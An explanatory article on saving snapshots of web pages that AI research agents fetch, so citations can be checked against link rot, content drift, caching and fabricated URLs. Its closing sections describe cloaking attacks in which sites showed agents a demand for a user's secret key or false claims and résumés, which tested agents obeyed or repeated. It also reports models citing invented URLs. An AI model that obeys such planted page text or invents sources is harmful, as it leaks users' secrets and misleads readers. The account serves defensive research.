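# Keeping copies of the web pages AI agents read, so that their citations can be checked later

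## What is a retrieval-time snapshot, and what problem does it solve?

A retrieval-time snapshot is a copy of what an AI agent received from a web page, saved when the agent fetched it. Several AI companies now sell agents that search the web and write reports with links, but a linked page may change or disappear before a reader opens it. The snapshot lets the reader check the agent's citation against the version the agent received.

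The operator of an agent is the company or person who runs it and usually holds its logs. The custodian of a snapshot is whoever stores it, which may be the operator, a library, a public archive or another outside party. When the operator is also the custodian, a reader who doubts the report has to rely on the operator for the evidence too.

### How an agent comes to cite a page

A research agent is a language model that works in many steps using tools, chiefly a search engine and a program that fetches web pages. *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The agent breaks the user's question into parts, turns each part into search queries, opens pages and then writes the report. Its later queries depend on what it has already found, so nobody can list in advance the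 pages it will read.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes a simple process. The model chooses an address from the conversation or an earlier search result, Anthropic's software retrieves the text at that address, and the model analyses the text and answers. The model therefore works from text that another program has passed to it, not from the page as a person would see it in a browser. An earlier edition of the documentation prints a sample result with the address, title, full text and time of retrieval, which together would make up most of a snapshot if somebody saved them.

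Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that adds citations after the research is finished. A lead agent sends out several subagents to search in parallel and combines what they find. A separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to identify where citations belong. An error can occur at any of these steps. A subagent may misread a page, the lead agent may merge figures from two pages, or the citation agent may attach the wrong link to a correct sentence.

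The reader gets much less information than the agent had. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, promises source links "so you can verify the information", along with a list of the sources and a history of the agent's activity. The sample citation in *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for developers, contains a web address, a page title and two numbers that mark a passage in the agent's answer. It includes none of the cited page's text, so a reader who wants to verify the claim has to open the link.

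### A link names a place

Each time someone follows a link, the server at that web address, or URL, sends whatever its owner currently has there, which may differ from what an earlier reader saw. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, a study of links in legal writing, point out that cited material survives only as long as its host, a third party, preserves it, and that the host may have little interest in doing so. They contrast this with print newspapers. A publisher can change an online story in a moment, but changing an old printed one would mean tracking down every copy that libraries hold.

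In an invented example, an agent reports on 3 March that a single bus ticket in some city costs 2.40 euros, and it cites the local transit company's fares page. On 1 April the page shows 2.60. In May a reader clicks the link in the report and finds 2.60.

There are two obvious explanations. The agent may have correctly read 2.40 in March, and the company has since changed the page. Or the page showed 2.60 all along and the agent got it wrong, perhaps by taking the figure from the line for a different ticket. The reader in May cannot tell which happened by comparing the report with the page, because the numbers would differ either way. News of a fare rise would make the first explanation more likely, but it would not establish what the page showed on 3 March, since companies sometimes update their websites before a new price applies, and sometimes well after.

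A snapshot from 3 March shows what text the agent read, and therefore whether it misreported the page. If the stored text gives 2.40 for a single ticket, the agent reported the page correctly and the page has since changed. If it gives 2.60, the agent made a mistake. The snapshot doesn't show what passengers paid, because the company's own page may have been out of date.

The United States Supreme Court ran into a very similar problem in a 2009 case, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, when it cited the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's website for the number of its stations and affiliates. The Corporation updates that number without dating the change. As Zittrain, Albert and Lessig note, a reader who finds a different figure there cannot tell from the page whether it has changed since the Court cited it.

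### Three ways for a citation to fail

Link rot means that a cited address no longer leads to the page. Content drift means that the address still works, but the page's content has changed since someone cited it. If the agent was right in March, the bus fare is a case of content drift. The older literature also uses the term "reference rot", but inconsistently. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) uses it for link rot and content drift together, whereas Zittrain, Albert and Lessig contrast it with link rot and use it to mean roughly content drift.

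Content drift is harder to notice. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, observe that a dead link at least produces an error message, while a reader who lands on a changed page "has no means to assess" whether it has changed. Their examples show how far pages differ in this respect. A scientific paper of August 2009 cited the homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, and archived copies from that May and that August differ completely in content and in layout. A table on an astronomy site at the University of Hawaii, cited in 1997, was still identical 19 years later. Nothing in either address would have warned the reader which kind of page it was. (How often each kind of failure occurs is a question for measurement, and the rates vary a good deal with the material.)

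AI agents sometimes cite fabricated URLs, addresses that the model made up and that never existed, which human authors seldom do. In a browser, a fabricated URL looks like link rot because both usually lead to a "not found" message. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish the two using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public archive of web pages. They class a dead address as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it holds none.

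This rule is reasonable for an outsider with no other evidence, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in a footnote. The Wayback Machine has missed many real pages, and the rule counts any of these that have since vanished as invented. They still call their rates of hallucinated addresses lower bounds, for other reasons, although this error raises the count.

The operator is better able to tell whether a cited page ever existed. A working capture system stores a snapshot of every page the agent fetches, so a stored snapshot shows that the address was real. A missing snapshot is weaker evidence that the address was invented, because the agent may have cited a real page that it saw in search results but never opened.

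### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A snapshot is a file, so whoever holds it can edit it. An operator whose agent misread the fare could open the stored page in April, change 2.60 to 2.40 and present it as proof that the agent was right. Hashes, digital signatures and timestamps are standard tools for detecting such tampering.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from the contents of a file. A toy version shows the principle. Computers store each character as a number. In the common ASCII table the digit 2 is 50, the full stop is 46, 4 is 52, 6 is 54 and 0 is 48. Let the toy hash be the sum of these numbers:

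- "2.40" gives 50 + 46 + 52 + 48 = 196
- "2.60" gives 50 + 46 + 54 + 48 = 198

Someone who wrote down 196 on 3 March can tell in May that a file containing "2.60" is not the original. This toy function is easy to fool, however, because "4.20" also adds up to 196. Real hash functions mix the contents so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same value. One widely used function, SHA-256, turns any input, from one word to a whole film, into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello", with a capital letter, starts with 185f8db3.

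A hash can reveal an edit only if whoever might edit the file cannot also replace the hash. If the operator keeps both in the same folder, it can change the price and save a new hash that matches the edited file. The comparison in May works only with a copy of the original hash that the operator could not change.

A digital signature connects a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to this file and this key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. If the operator signs the snapshot of the fares page, the reader can confirm that the operator vouches for that text, but not that the text came from the transit company, since an operator can also sign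 an invented page.

The agent's software normally records when it fetched a page, but that record is only as reliable as whoever controls the software and its clock. A trusted timestamp is a statement from an outside party that a given hash existed by a given time. The operator sends the hash, and the outside party adds the date and time and signs the result, without needing to see the page. A trusted timestamp of 3 March on the snapshot with 2.40 shows that the operator didn't add the figure after a complaint in May. It sets only a latest possible date for the file, and a page invented on 3 March would receive the same timestamp as a real one.

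### Four questions about a record

These tools do different jobs, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another. For any record of a fetched page, a checker may want to know:

1. **What did the agent receive?** In the example, whether the text that reached the model had 2.40 or 2.60 next to the single ticket. Only the stored text can show this directly. A hash by itself cannot, although it can confirm a copy of the text that turns up somewhere else.
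2. **When did the agent receive it?** The software's own note gives a time, if the checker trusts the operator. A trusted timestamp gives a latest possible time without that trust.
3. **Did the website really send it?** The text could come from the transit company's server, from a faulty program in between, or from someone's imagination. Neither a hash nor the operator's signature is evidence on this point. It calls for origin proof, meaning evidence checkable by others that a particular server sent particular content, and that is the hardest of the four to get.
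4. **Is the record unaltered since?** Here hashes do well, as long as somebody other than the custodian holds one from the time of the fetch.

An operator can have a good answer to one of these questions and no answer to another. For example, it might hold a perfectly preserved file, signed and timestamped on 3 March, that never came from the transit company. Or it might hold the company's real page in an unsigned file, with no outside evidence of its date. A reader who already trusts the operator needs little more than the stored text. The other three questions become important in a dispute, especially when the operator has something to lose by admitting an error.

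### From archived footnotes to agents' reports

People were keeping copies of what they cited before AI agents existed. Scholars expect others to be able to check their references. Klein and colleagues recall that this was always possible in the age of print, even if it meant visiting several libraries, but it was no longer assured once authors began to cite ordinary web pages. Legal librarians were among the first to respond. From 2007 the Chesapeake Digital Preservation Group saved copies of online documents that it thought lawyers might need, and later compared them with what the original addresses returned. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig then proposed to make copying part of citing, through a library-backed service called Perma.cc, which is open to authors, editors and courts, according to ABA Journal's *‘Link rot’ is degrading legal research and case cites*. By 2016 a research centre at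 the Law Library of Congress was linking the footnotes of its new reports to archived copies, according to *Law Library of Congress Implements Solution for Link and Reference Rot* (2016).

Researchers who studied scholarly links also found that the date of a copy matters. A page archived two years before or after the citation may differ from what the author read, so Klein and colleagues counted a copy as representative only if an archive had made it close to the time of the reference. No consistent, machine-readable record existed of when an author viewed a page, so Jones and colleagues had to use the article's publication date instead.

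Agents largely avoid this difficulty because the software that requests the page can record the time to the second and already holds the text the model is about to read. The operator can save that text without revisiting the website or guessing which archived version is closest. Web archives have a standard file format for such captures, called WARC. The operator only has to save the copy and keep it long enough for citations to be checked.

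Current products do not guarantee that. OpenAI advises developers to record research requests and tool calls, and its own system keeps request logs for 30 days if the developer has turned storage on. OpenAI also tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat deletes the research reports in it. Even if the 30-day log included the text of the fares page, an entry made on 3 March would expire on 2 April, the day after the new price appeared and about a month before the reader clicks the link in May.

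## How often do cited pages vanish or change?

Rao and colleagues reported in April 2026 that 5% to 18% of the links AI systems cite do not open, depending on the system. They classed 3% to 13% of all cited links as fabricated URLs and attributed the remaining failures to link rot. Checking whether links open misses content drift, in which a page still loads but its content has changed. Researchers can find drift only by comparing the page with an older copy or with what the citing author wrote about it. The best-known studies that made such comparisons looked at links in scholarly articles, court opinions and newspapers.

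### Dead and fabricated links in AI answers

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, is a benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Another team had already collected answers to them from 23 AI systems, and Rao and colleagues analysed ten of these systems, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents, and the other eight were search-augmented models, which run a single search before they answer. The paper gives a total of 53,090 URLs for DRBench, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and it does not explain the gap. The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these to three search-augmented models and gathered 168,021 URLs.

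A program then requested each address. Web servers answer with a status code, such as 200 (the page follows), 404 (not found) or 403 (access refused). The researchers counted an address as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned an error code other than 403. They excepted 403 because many publishers refuse automated visitors but let people in. They classed a non-resolving address as stale if the Wayback Machine held a copy and as fabricated if it did not.

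Four of the ten DRBench systems show how much the results differ:

| System | Links | Did not open | No archived copy ("fabricated") | Archived copy ("stale") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

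Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate a larger share of their links than search-augmented models do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two agents. Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's fabricated a smaller share than the search-augmented average, so the 10.7% figure reflects Google's product more than deep research in general. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not look inside either system to check. They recommend that developers restrict agents in this way. An operator that saves a snapshot of every fetched page could enforce the restriction by rejecting any link without a snapshot.

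The ExpertQA links came from the results of the models' search tools, not from the citations the models wrote. About 8.2% of these links did not open, ranging from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the rate ran from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude it reached 17.4% in medicine. These rates measure how often search tools return pages that won't open, and are weak evidence of how often models invent URLs. The range of 3% to 13% for fabricated URLs comes from DRBench alone.

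All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones, which may do better or worse. Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Rao and colleagues, had concluded from medical questions that models with web search avoid fabricated URLs, but these results overturned that finding.

### Does a missing archive copy prove fabrication?

The rule miscounts real pages that vanished without an archived copy. The size of this error depends on what share of vanished pages the archive holds.

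The Internet Archive's blog post *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) uses data from Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), which sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of crawled web pages. Every page in the sample had therefore existed at some point. In the general part of the sample, about a million pages, the Internet Archive counts 27% as dead, and the Wayback Machine held copies of slightly under half of these. The rule that a dead page is fabricated if the Wayback Machine has no copy would have been wrong about the rest.

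Coverage was much better for links from 2013 New York Times articles. Some 40% of them were dead, and the Wayback Machine held about 96%. The Internet Archive warns that this figure overstates its coverage, since the sample started from newspaper pages it had already saved. Coverage of the pages that agents cite may fall anywhere between these two cases. Some sites also block the archive. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Reddit said in August 2025 that it would block the archive from saving its posts.

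A little arithmetic shows what this does to the results. Let *N* be the share of links that do not open, *S* the share that do not open but have an archived copy, and *c* the fraction of real dead pages that the archive holds. The share of links to real dead pages is then *S*/*c*, and the share of fabricated links is:

*F* = *N* − *S*/*c*

Rao and colleagues in effect assume that the archive holds every real page that has since died. For Google's agent, 18.5% of cited links don't work, including 5.2% that have an archived copy. If the archive holds 96% of real dead pages, then 13.1% of cited links point to pages that never existed, which is close to the published figure. If it holds half, that share falls to 8.1%.

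For OpenAI's agent, if the archive holds 96% of the dead pages it cited, the corrected share of fabricated links is 3.2%. Coverage can't be as low as one half, because anything below 65% would make the result negative. At exactly 65%, none of the agent's links would be fabricated. The gap between the two agents therefore remains after the correction, but OpenAI's uncorrected 3.5% might consist largely of real pages that no one archived. GPT-4.1 had no stale links, so the correction leaves its 5.4% unchanged, but that figure represents only about 18 links.

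Despite this miscount, the authors defend their rates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded 403 responses. But when they opened 383 such addresses from ExpertQA in a real browser, they judged 99.7% of them not to be dead. 403 responses made up at most 17% of any model's links, so if that judgment is right, the exclusion leaves out dead links amounting to at most about 0.05% of a model's total (0.3% of 17%).

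Most of the other unclear responses, such as failed connections, also turned out to come from working sites, which is a reason to expect the count to be too high. According to the paper, the main measurement treated a failed connection as a dead link, but about half of those sites worked in the browser test. A live page that timed out and had no archived copy would have been counted as fabricated.

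There is better reason to suspect an undercount. The browser test counted pages as "not dead" even when the browser also met a paywall or a bot check, as it did for 84% of the 403 responses. A publisher's site may block requests for real and invented addresses alike, so the test doesn't show whether those pages exist. Other sites return code 200 for addresses that don't exist and show an error message or the homepage, so an invented address there is counted as a working link.

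Some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and Rao and colleagues did not measure which effect is larger. Their claim that 3% to 13% is a lower bound therefore does not hold, and the range is better treated as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

### Checking links before the report goes out

The same authors wrote urlhealth, a small program that a model can call to test its links while writing. The *urlhealth* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists four possible verdicts. A link that returns code 200 is live. A link that returns code 404 is either dead or "likely hallucinated", by the same archive rule. Any other result is classed as unknown.

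Rao and colleagues gave the tool to three models and had them answer 435 ExpertQA questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, so 7.5% of the links in its final answers still did not resolve.

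These are large gains for an 83-line program, but they apply only to links that the tool can classify as working or broken. It marked between 10% and 20% of the links that the three models proposed as unknown. These include links to sites that have disappeared entirely, because the connection fails before any 404 can be returned. The tool also checks only the address, so a model can replace an invented link with a working one whose page does not support the sentence, and the new link will pass. A link that works on the day of the report may also break a month later.

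### How quickly pages disappear

About a quarter of the web pages that Pew Research Center sampled from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible in October 2023. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for pages from 2023, according to Pew's summary, quoted by Bailey in *Pew Research Center*. Pages missing from sites that still worked made up 16% of the sample, and another 9% had been on sites that no longer existed, according to The Independent's *The internet is disappearing, study says*.

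Other samples give very different rates. The Internet Archive reports that researchers at Old Dominion University took 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's index for 1996 to 2021 and found about 65% dead in 2023. Most had stopped working within their first few years. A Library of Congress check of one collection (2022) found that 73% of the addresses that had originally returned a 200 code were still available and 18% were completely offline.

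Pew's 8% is the most relevant of these figures for an agent's report because it covers pages less than a year old. But Pew sampled the web at random, while agents cite pages that search engines rank highly, and those may well last longer.

### Pages that open but have changed

For *Perma*, Zittrain, Albert and Lessig collected 555 links from United States Supreme Court opinions, the earliest from 1996. In June 2013, research assistants compared the 353 pages that returned code 200, which signals success, with the footnotes that cited them. They found the cited material on 277 pages, half of the original 555. Only five of the other 76 pages had updated text. Most were cases of link rot despite the success code: 32 links redirected to a different page, and 29 led to an error message.

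The same team reports a worse result for three Harvard law journals, where only 27% to 34% of the sampled links still led to the cited material. This probably overstates the loss, because dead links made up a much larger share of the sample than of the journals' links. The team wanted enough links with each status code to check every code separately. For the *Harvard Law Review*, links with an error code made up about 62% of the sample but only a third of all links. Multiplying the share of all links that returned status code 200 (success) by the share of those that still held the cited material gives 38% to 45% for the three journals.

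Jones and colleagues used software instead of readers, so they could study far more links. They began with 1,059,742 references to ordinary web pages in scientific articles from 1997 to 2012. For each reference, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy before the article appeared and the first copy after it. If the two copies got the highest possible score on four measures of text similarity, the researchers assumed the author had seen the same text. About 30% of the references passed this test.

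In August 2015, Jones and colleagues requested those pages again. About 21% returned nothing. Of the 241,091 others whose text the software could compare with the archived copy, 76% had changed, according to *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016), a blog post about the study. The same post reports that 52% of the references with comparable copies from before and after publication had already changed between the two. Jones and colleagues excluded these pages, so the 76% applies to the more stable ones.

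Any difference in a page's text counts as a change here. The transit company's fares page from the bus-fare example has drifted if the price rises from 2.40 to 2.60, but also if the company only adds a line to the page's menu. The similarity scores do not separate these cases well, because a single changed digit barely affects them, while a redesign that leaves the fare alone can affect them a great deal. This broad definition of change explains much of the gap between the 76% and the five updated pages among the Supreme Court's links, where the assistants checked only whether the cited information was still there, which is what matters to somebody checking a citation.

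A later study of New York Times links found a rate between these two. Zittrain and a different team examined about two million links in 2021 and found that 25% of those to specific pages no longer worked, including 72% of those from 1998, according to the Internet Archive. Of the links that still worked, 13% no longer led to the original content, the team wrote in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

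These links were often many years old, whereas a reader may open an agent's report within weeks. Jones and colleagues summarise two studies of shorter periods. Adar and colleagues tracked web page elements such as headings and paragraphs, and found that typically 95% survived a week, 63% survived five weeks and 11% survived a year. Jackson sampled pages from the UK Web Archive and found that after two years about 60% were gone or unrecognisably different. Both results suggest that a page can change noticeably in two months, the delay in the bus-fare example, though neither measures how often a cited sentence changes.

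### Which failures a snapshot can tell apart

The table compares what a link checker finds with what the operator's snapshots show, assuming the operator saved every page its agent fetched and did not alter the copies.

| Failure | What a link checker finds | What the snapshots show | Does a snapshot tell it apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated URL | Usually an error and no archived copy, as with a real page that no archive saved | No snapshot of a page at that address | Partly. The agent may have cited a real page that it saw only in search results |
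| Dead page | An error, or code 200 if the site redirects to its homepage | The page as the agent received it | Yes. The address worked when the agent fetched it |
| Drifted page | A working link | The earlier text, which a reader can compare with the current page | Yes |
| Page blocked to checkers | Code 403 or "unknown", although the page may open for a person | The page, or the refusal notice if the site blocked the agent too | Yes, if the agent tried to open the page |

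## What does an agent actually see when it reads a page?

The programs that pass a web page to an agent's model turn it into text and usually shorten it, and any of them can drop the number the agent was looking for. Some tools don't contact the website and instead pass on a copy that a search engine or the tool's provider made earlier. "The page as the agent received it" can therefore mean several different texts, and an operator has to choose which to save.

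### From server to model

A page can go through five stages on its way to the model:

1. The server sends a file, usually written in HTML, the language of web pages. Servers can send different files to different visitors, so this file may already differ from what a reader would get.
2. A browser runs the page's scripts, small programs that add or change content, often after requesting more data. Some fetching tools skip this stage and lose whatever the scripts would have added.
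3. A program extracts the text. Pictures disappear, so a fare table published as an image leaves nothing behind. Formatting disappears too, and an old price that the page shows crossed out can end up looking like a current one.
4. The tool shortens the text. It may cut it at a fixed length, filter it, or have a second model summarise it.
5. The software converts what remains into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and adds them to the model's context, which is everything the model can take into account at that moment. The conversion loses next to nothing, but room in the context is limited, and in a long research task the software may remove or condense pages that the agent read earlier.

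Tools shorten pages in different ways. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by default cuts the server's file at 750,000 bytes before it extracts any text, and then passes on at most 20,000 characters. If a page starts with a lot of code, the byte limit alone could remove its text. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has a fetch tool with a plain mode, a default mode called "agentic", and an optional setting for a model. This suggests that a second model can process the page before the agent's own model receives it.

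With the newer versions of Anthropic's tools, the company's model, Claude, can write a short program that picks out the relevant parts of a page, and only the program's output enters the context. Anthropic announced in a blog post, *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, that this would be on by default for two of its models. On the fares page, a filter that kept every line containing "single ticket" would keep the price but remove a note at the bottom about a fare rise on 1 April.

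### A price that a script loads

Suppose the transit company in the bus-fare example keeps some of its prices in a separate data file. The HTML that its server sends might then contain these lines:

```html
<tr><td>Single ticket</td><td id="single"></td></tr>
<tr><td>Day ticket</td><td>6.80</td></tr>
<script src="fares.js"></script>
```

The cell next to "Single ticket" is empty. A browser runs the script, which requests the data file, finds 2.40 there and writes it into the cell. A person looking at the screen sees a price for both tickets. A tool that doesn't run scripts extracts only this:

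```
Single ticket
Day ticket 6.80
```

A careful model would answer that it could not find the single fare. A less careful one might take 6.80 from the line below, or give an older price from its training data. The citation would point to the right page, but a reader who opened the link a minute later would see a different figure, although nobody had changed the page. The result is more confusing if the company left last year's price, say 2.20, in the cell for the script to overwrite. The agent would then accurately report 2.20 from text that hardly any human visitor sees.

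Anthropic warns developers that its fetch tool does not support pages that depend on JavaScript, the language of nearly all web page scripts. *Platform Comparisons* (2026), an independent tester's website, notes that the tool often returns little or no prose from pages built largely by scripts.

### Where to take the copy

The capture point is the stage between the web server and the model where the operator copies the page. The table shows what a copy from each point would contain if the tool ran no scripts and the fare was 2.40.

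| Capture point | Content of the copy | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's file | HTML with an empty cell | What the fetching program received | The price, unless the operator also saves the data file |
| Page after scripts | "Single ticket 2.40" | What a person with a browser would have seen | What the model read |
| Extracted text | "Single ticket" without a price | What the extraction kept | Whether the tool then cut or filtered the text |
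| Text in the model's context | The same text, or less | Whether the agent misreported what it read | Whether the website sent it |

The most important copy for checking a citation is the text in the model's context, because only that copy shows directly whether the agent misread its source. The best second copy to keep is the server's file, because a checker can compare the two to find where an error arose. For example, if the file contains a price of 2.40 and the context does not, extraction or shortening removed it.

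A copy of a page saved after its scripts have run can be misleading if it is the only copy kept. An operator might open the fares page in a browser after the agent has finished and save it. The saved page would show 2.40, and the agent would seem to have misread the price, even though it never received that figure.

Operators that run their own fetching software can copy the page at any of these points. Many others rent a fetching tool from the company that supplies the model, and they can save only what the tool returns.

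### What the providers' tools return

The table compares Anthropic's fetch tool with the tools described in the 2026 versions of three developer guides: Anthropic's *Web search tool*, OpenAI's *Web search* and Google Cloud's *URL context*.

| Tool | Page text that the operator gets | Time that the operator gets | Live page or stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web fetch | Full extracted text, or the original file for a PDF | Time of retrieval | Sometimes a stored copy |
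| Anthropic, web search | Encrypted text, plus up to 150 readable characters per citation | When the site was last updated | Described as real-time |
| OpenAI, web search | None among the documented fields | None among the documented fields | Live access by default, stored copies only if the developer chooses |
| Google Cloud, URL context | None in the documented metadata, which gives the address and whether retrieval worked | None in the documented metadata | Google's index first, the live page if the index lacks it |

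Anthropic's fetch tool comes closest to supplying a snapshot. Among the platforms that *Platform Comparisons* covers, only Claude's included the raw result of the fetch in its response. When Claude filters a page with a program of its own, however, it reads the program's output instead of the full text in the response, so the operator has to save that output as well. The tool's newest versions also have a setting that leaves fetched content out of the response, and developers who use it to save space lose the snapshot.

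For PDF files, Anthropic's software extracts the text for the model, but the sample response in its guide contains the original file. An operator can therefore show exactly which document the tool retrieved, but would have to repeat the extraction to estimate what the model read.

To continue a conversation, the developer sends the encrypted text from Anthropic's search tool back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's software decrypts it for the model. An operator can store this text, but neither the operator nor a reader can use it to check a fare. The short readable quotation may be enough to check a single price, if it includes that price.

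OpenAI's tool returns the addresses the model cited and a log of its actions, such as searching or opening a page. Developers can also request every address the model consulted, which is usually a longer list. Some entries are live data feeds with labels such as "oai-weather", so there may be no web page to capture. Two settings control how much text from the results reaches the model, but developers don't see which parts were left out.

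An operator that uses such a tool can fetch each cited page again for its own records. That second copy shows what the operator's software received, perhaps minutes later and from a different network, and it may not match what the model read. A safer arrangement is to give the model a fetching program that the operator runs, so that the text passes through the operator's hands on its way to the model. (Contract terms may also limit what an operator can store from a provider's tool.)

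### What a retrieval time refers to

When a tool fetches a page live, the model receives it within seconds of the server sending it, so one timestamp can describe both events. Many tools keep a cache, a store of earlier copies, so that they don't have to request the same page again. The model may receive a cached copy days or weeks after the server sent it.

Anthropic tells developers that its fetch tool caches results and may not return the latest version of a page. Each result includes a retrieved_at field, which Anthropic describes as the time "when the content was retrieved". For a cached page, this could be when the tool fetched the page from the website or when it read the copy in the cache. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, versions of the tool from March 2026 onwards have an option to bypass the cache. An operator that cares about dates has good reason to use it.

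A developer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod ran into what was probably a stale copy of a page. According to Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, Claude kept giving the limits in the documentation for Slack, a workplace messaging service, as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, when the page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude linked to the correct page but repeated the wrong figures even when the developer switched models. The developer considers the cache the most likely cause, though the account does not prove it. A reader who followed the link would have thought Claude had simply misread the page.

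Other providers routinely use stored copies. Google Cloud's tool tries Google's search index first and requests the live page only if the index has no copy, although Google Cloud describes the tool as fetching live pages. The same guide warns that some information may be stale. According to AWS's *Web search*, both searching and fetching on Amazon's cloud service run by default on a stored snapshot of the web inside Amazon's own systems. If a page is missing from that snapshot, the model may report the gap or answer from whatever else it has.

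*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace which copies of a page chatbots read. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town. The server filled the blanks with different marker words for each visitor, telling visitors apart by their network and by their User-Agent, the line in a web request that names the program making it. Some visitors were crawlers, which are programs that collect pages automatically. If a chatbot later repeated words that only Google's crawler had received, the chatbot's text had come through Google. The researchers ignored single-word matches and estimated the odds of two words matching by chance at around one in a million.

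The sites stayed online for two months before the researchers questioned 22 chatbots about them in March and April 2026. Four chatbots found nothing, and ten of the other 18 returned text that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Nobody had publicly documented some of these connections, such as Perplexity's use of text served to Google's crawler. The Google requests came from Google's own network, so they weren't from other programs using its crawler's name. The paper's counts differ slightly, with eleven such chatbots in its tables and eight at the start of a later passage, but all three figures are a large share of the chatbots tested.

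Seiden and colleagues then took half of the sites offline and gave the other half a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups of sites. ChatGPT and Claude still returned text from the offline sites after two weeks. An offline site cannot send anything, so these chatbots must have used stored copies.

This adds a third explanation for the mismatch in the bus-fare example. Suppose the price on the page rose to 2.60 on 1 March, and a search engine had last copied the page on 20 February. On 3 March the agent's tool supplies that copy. The operator's snapshot accurately records that the agent received 2.40 on 3 March, but a reader would conclude that the page showed 2.40 that day. The agent copied its source correctly, but its report was already out of date when it was written. A trusted timestamp doesn't help, because it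 records when the snapshot was made, not when the search engine copied the page.

A useful record would therefore give both the time the website sent the page and the time the model received it. If the provider discloses only one of these times, or neither, the operator can vouch only for when its own software received the result. A cached snapshot also doesn't prove that the cited address was working that day, as the offline sites show.

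The study doesn't show how old the stored copies usually are. Each crawler got the same marker words on every visit, so the words identify the crawler but not the date of its visit. Words that changed every day would have identified both. The study also doesn't measure how often an ordinary question brings up stored text, because the researchers wrote the second of their two prompts to draw out sources other than a live fetch. They used 20 small, new sites and sent all their questions from one American university's network. They tested chatbots, and a research agent built on the same model as a chatbot may use different tools.

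### Different pages for different visitors

Even a live fetch may return a page that the reader never sees, because some websites serve different versions of a page to different visitors. Website owners have long used this practice, called cloaking, to raise their search rankings by showing search engines a page that people don't get, according to The Hacker News.

Zychlinski (2025) argues in *A Whole New World* that AI agents are easy targets for the same trick. Many run on a few common automation programs or from data centres, and some companies publish the names their agents use, so a server can often tell them from human visitors. To test this, Zychlinski built a small internal website that showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed agents a demand to identify themselves with a secret key from the user's computer. Cursor, a programming tool, complied when it ran on models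 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper reports success in all cases but not the number of attempts. This test aimed to steal a secret, but a server could use the same method to show an agent a false price.

*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the security company SPLX, describes a website for a fictional designer. The site showed human visitors a normal portfolio but showed AI tools invented scandals, which the tools repeated as fact. In a second test, an AI browser ranked five fictional job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's page showed AI visitors an embellished résumé, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26. The other four scores were the same in both runs, which suggests that the altered résumé made the difference. However, SPLX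 sells protection against such attacks and does not say how many times it ran each test.

Seiden and colleagues also cloaked their sites, in a sense, by showing every visitor different details, and 18 chatbots repeated them. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it may seem, because the researchers asked the chatbots to relay the sites' descriptions of themselves even if no other source confirmed them, and there are no other sources on an invented person.

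None of this shows how common cloaking against agents is on the open web. Zychlinski leaves that measurement to future work, and SPLX reports only its own controlled tests. Some differences between versions are defensive. Seiden and colleagues note that website owners use blocking tools that send unwanted crawlers an error, a test to check that the visitor is human, or a decoy page. A decoy could end up in an agent's report even if nobody meant to deceive the report's readers.

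To a reader, cloaking looks much like fabrication, because in both cases the link works, the page is harmless, and the cited claim isn't there. A reader can use a snapshot to tell the two apart only if they trust the operator, who could have invented the text and blamed cloaking.

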